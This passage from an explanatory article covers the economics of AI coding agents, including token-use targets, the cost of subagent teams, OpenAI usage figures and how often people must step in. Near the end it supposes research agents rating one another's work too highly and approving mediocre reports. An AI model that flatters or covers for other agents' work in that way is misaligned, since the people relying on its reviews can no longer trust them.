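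There is even less evidence of benefit in the wider economy. Fowler describes a disagreement between Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, and Laurie Voss. Slok finds no sign of AI paying off outside the technology sector. Voss answers that judging AI on today's data is like judging the internet in 1997, though he agrees that the shares are in a bubble. Both could be right, and their dispute doesn't matter to a programmer deciding whether to run ten agents next week.

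### Rewards for using tokens

Use grew partly because employers rewarded it. Meta tied performance evaluations to how many tokens people used, and theahura reports that a friend there had two agents talk to each other all day to raise her numbers. The practice became known as "tokenmaxxing". The Pragmatic Engineer first reported on it on 16 April 2026, according to its *early trends*.

theahura, who advises teams on using AI, defends the executives up to a point. Many senior engineers were refusing to try the tools at all, and a crude target got them started. By June nearly everyone was using AI to code at least a little, prices had gone up, and companies were withdrawing their unlimited budgets.

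The defence is reasonable if the target lasts only a few months and is meant to persuade. A lasting token target rewards the wrong thing, because a programmer who solves a problem with one agent scores worse than a colleague who uses twenty. It also makes token use a poor measure of how useful the company's staff find agents.

theahura nevertheless expects heavy spending to return for a better reason. Agents used to build on their own mistakes, so a longer run often made the work worse, and now more tokens generally lead to a better result. The experiments by Lyu and colleagues support this, but only modestly, since their teams of subagents cost about three times as much as one agent and usually scored a few points higher. Whether those points are worth the money depends on the job. For a security hole in a bank's software they might be, and for a marketing page almost certainly not.

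### Other knowledge work

Usage data from OpenAI gives some support to McKenzie's larger forecast. According to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*, the company's lawyers, recruiters and finance staff switched to Codex later than its engineers but much faster. The average lawyer or recruiter there now gets more than 85% of their output tokens from Codex rather than ChatGPT.

Among outside organisations, Codex accounted for 63.3% of output tokens in June, but only 17.3% of users had used it. Agents produce far more text per request than chatbots do, so a few busy people can account for most of the tokens, and the high share doesn't necessarily mean a similar change has taken place. Johnston and colleagues also stress that OpenAI is unusual. Its staff know the models well, face no limits on use, and work for a company that wants them to use agents.

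These figures measure how much text agents produce, which is a poor guide to whether a lawyer could rely on it. OpenAI's September report better shows where agents still need people, at least in research. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

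That doesn't refute McKenzie, who expects people to manage the agents and presumably to send bad work back. Agents could do some of the checking, as they do in many multiagent systems for software. But if research agents rated one another's work too highly, they could approve mediocre reports, and a hundred agents could leave a person with a hundred such reports to read.

Programmers can avoid much of this because they have test suites. Voss thinks the real gains will come wherever someone can build a way to prove that an answer is right. Some office work already has one. For example, an agent that reconciles a fund's trades with its broker's records can check whether the two sets match, so a company could run many such agents with little supervision. There is no similar check for whether a contract is safe to sign, so a lawyer who gets opinions from ten agents still has to read the contract.
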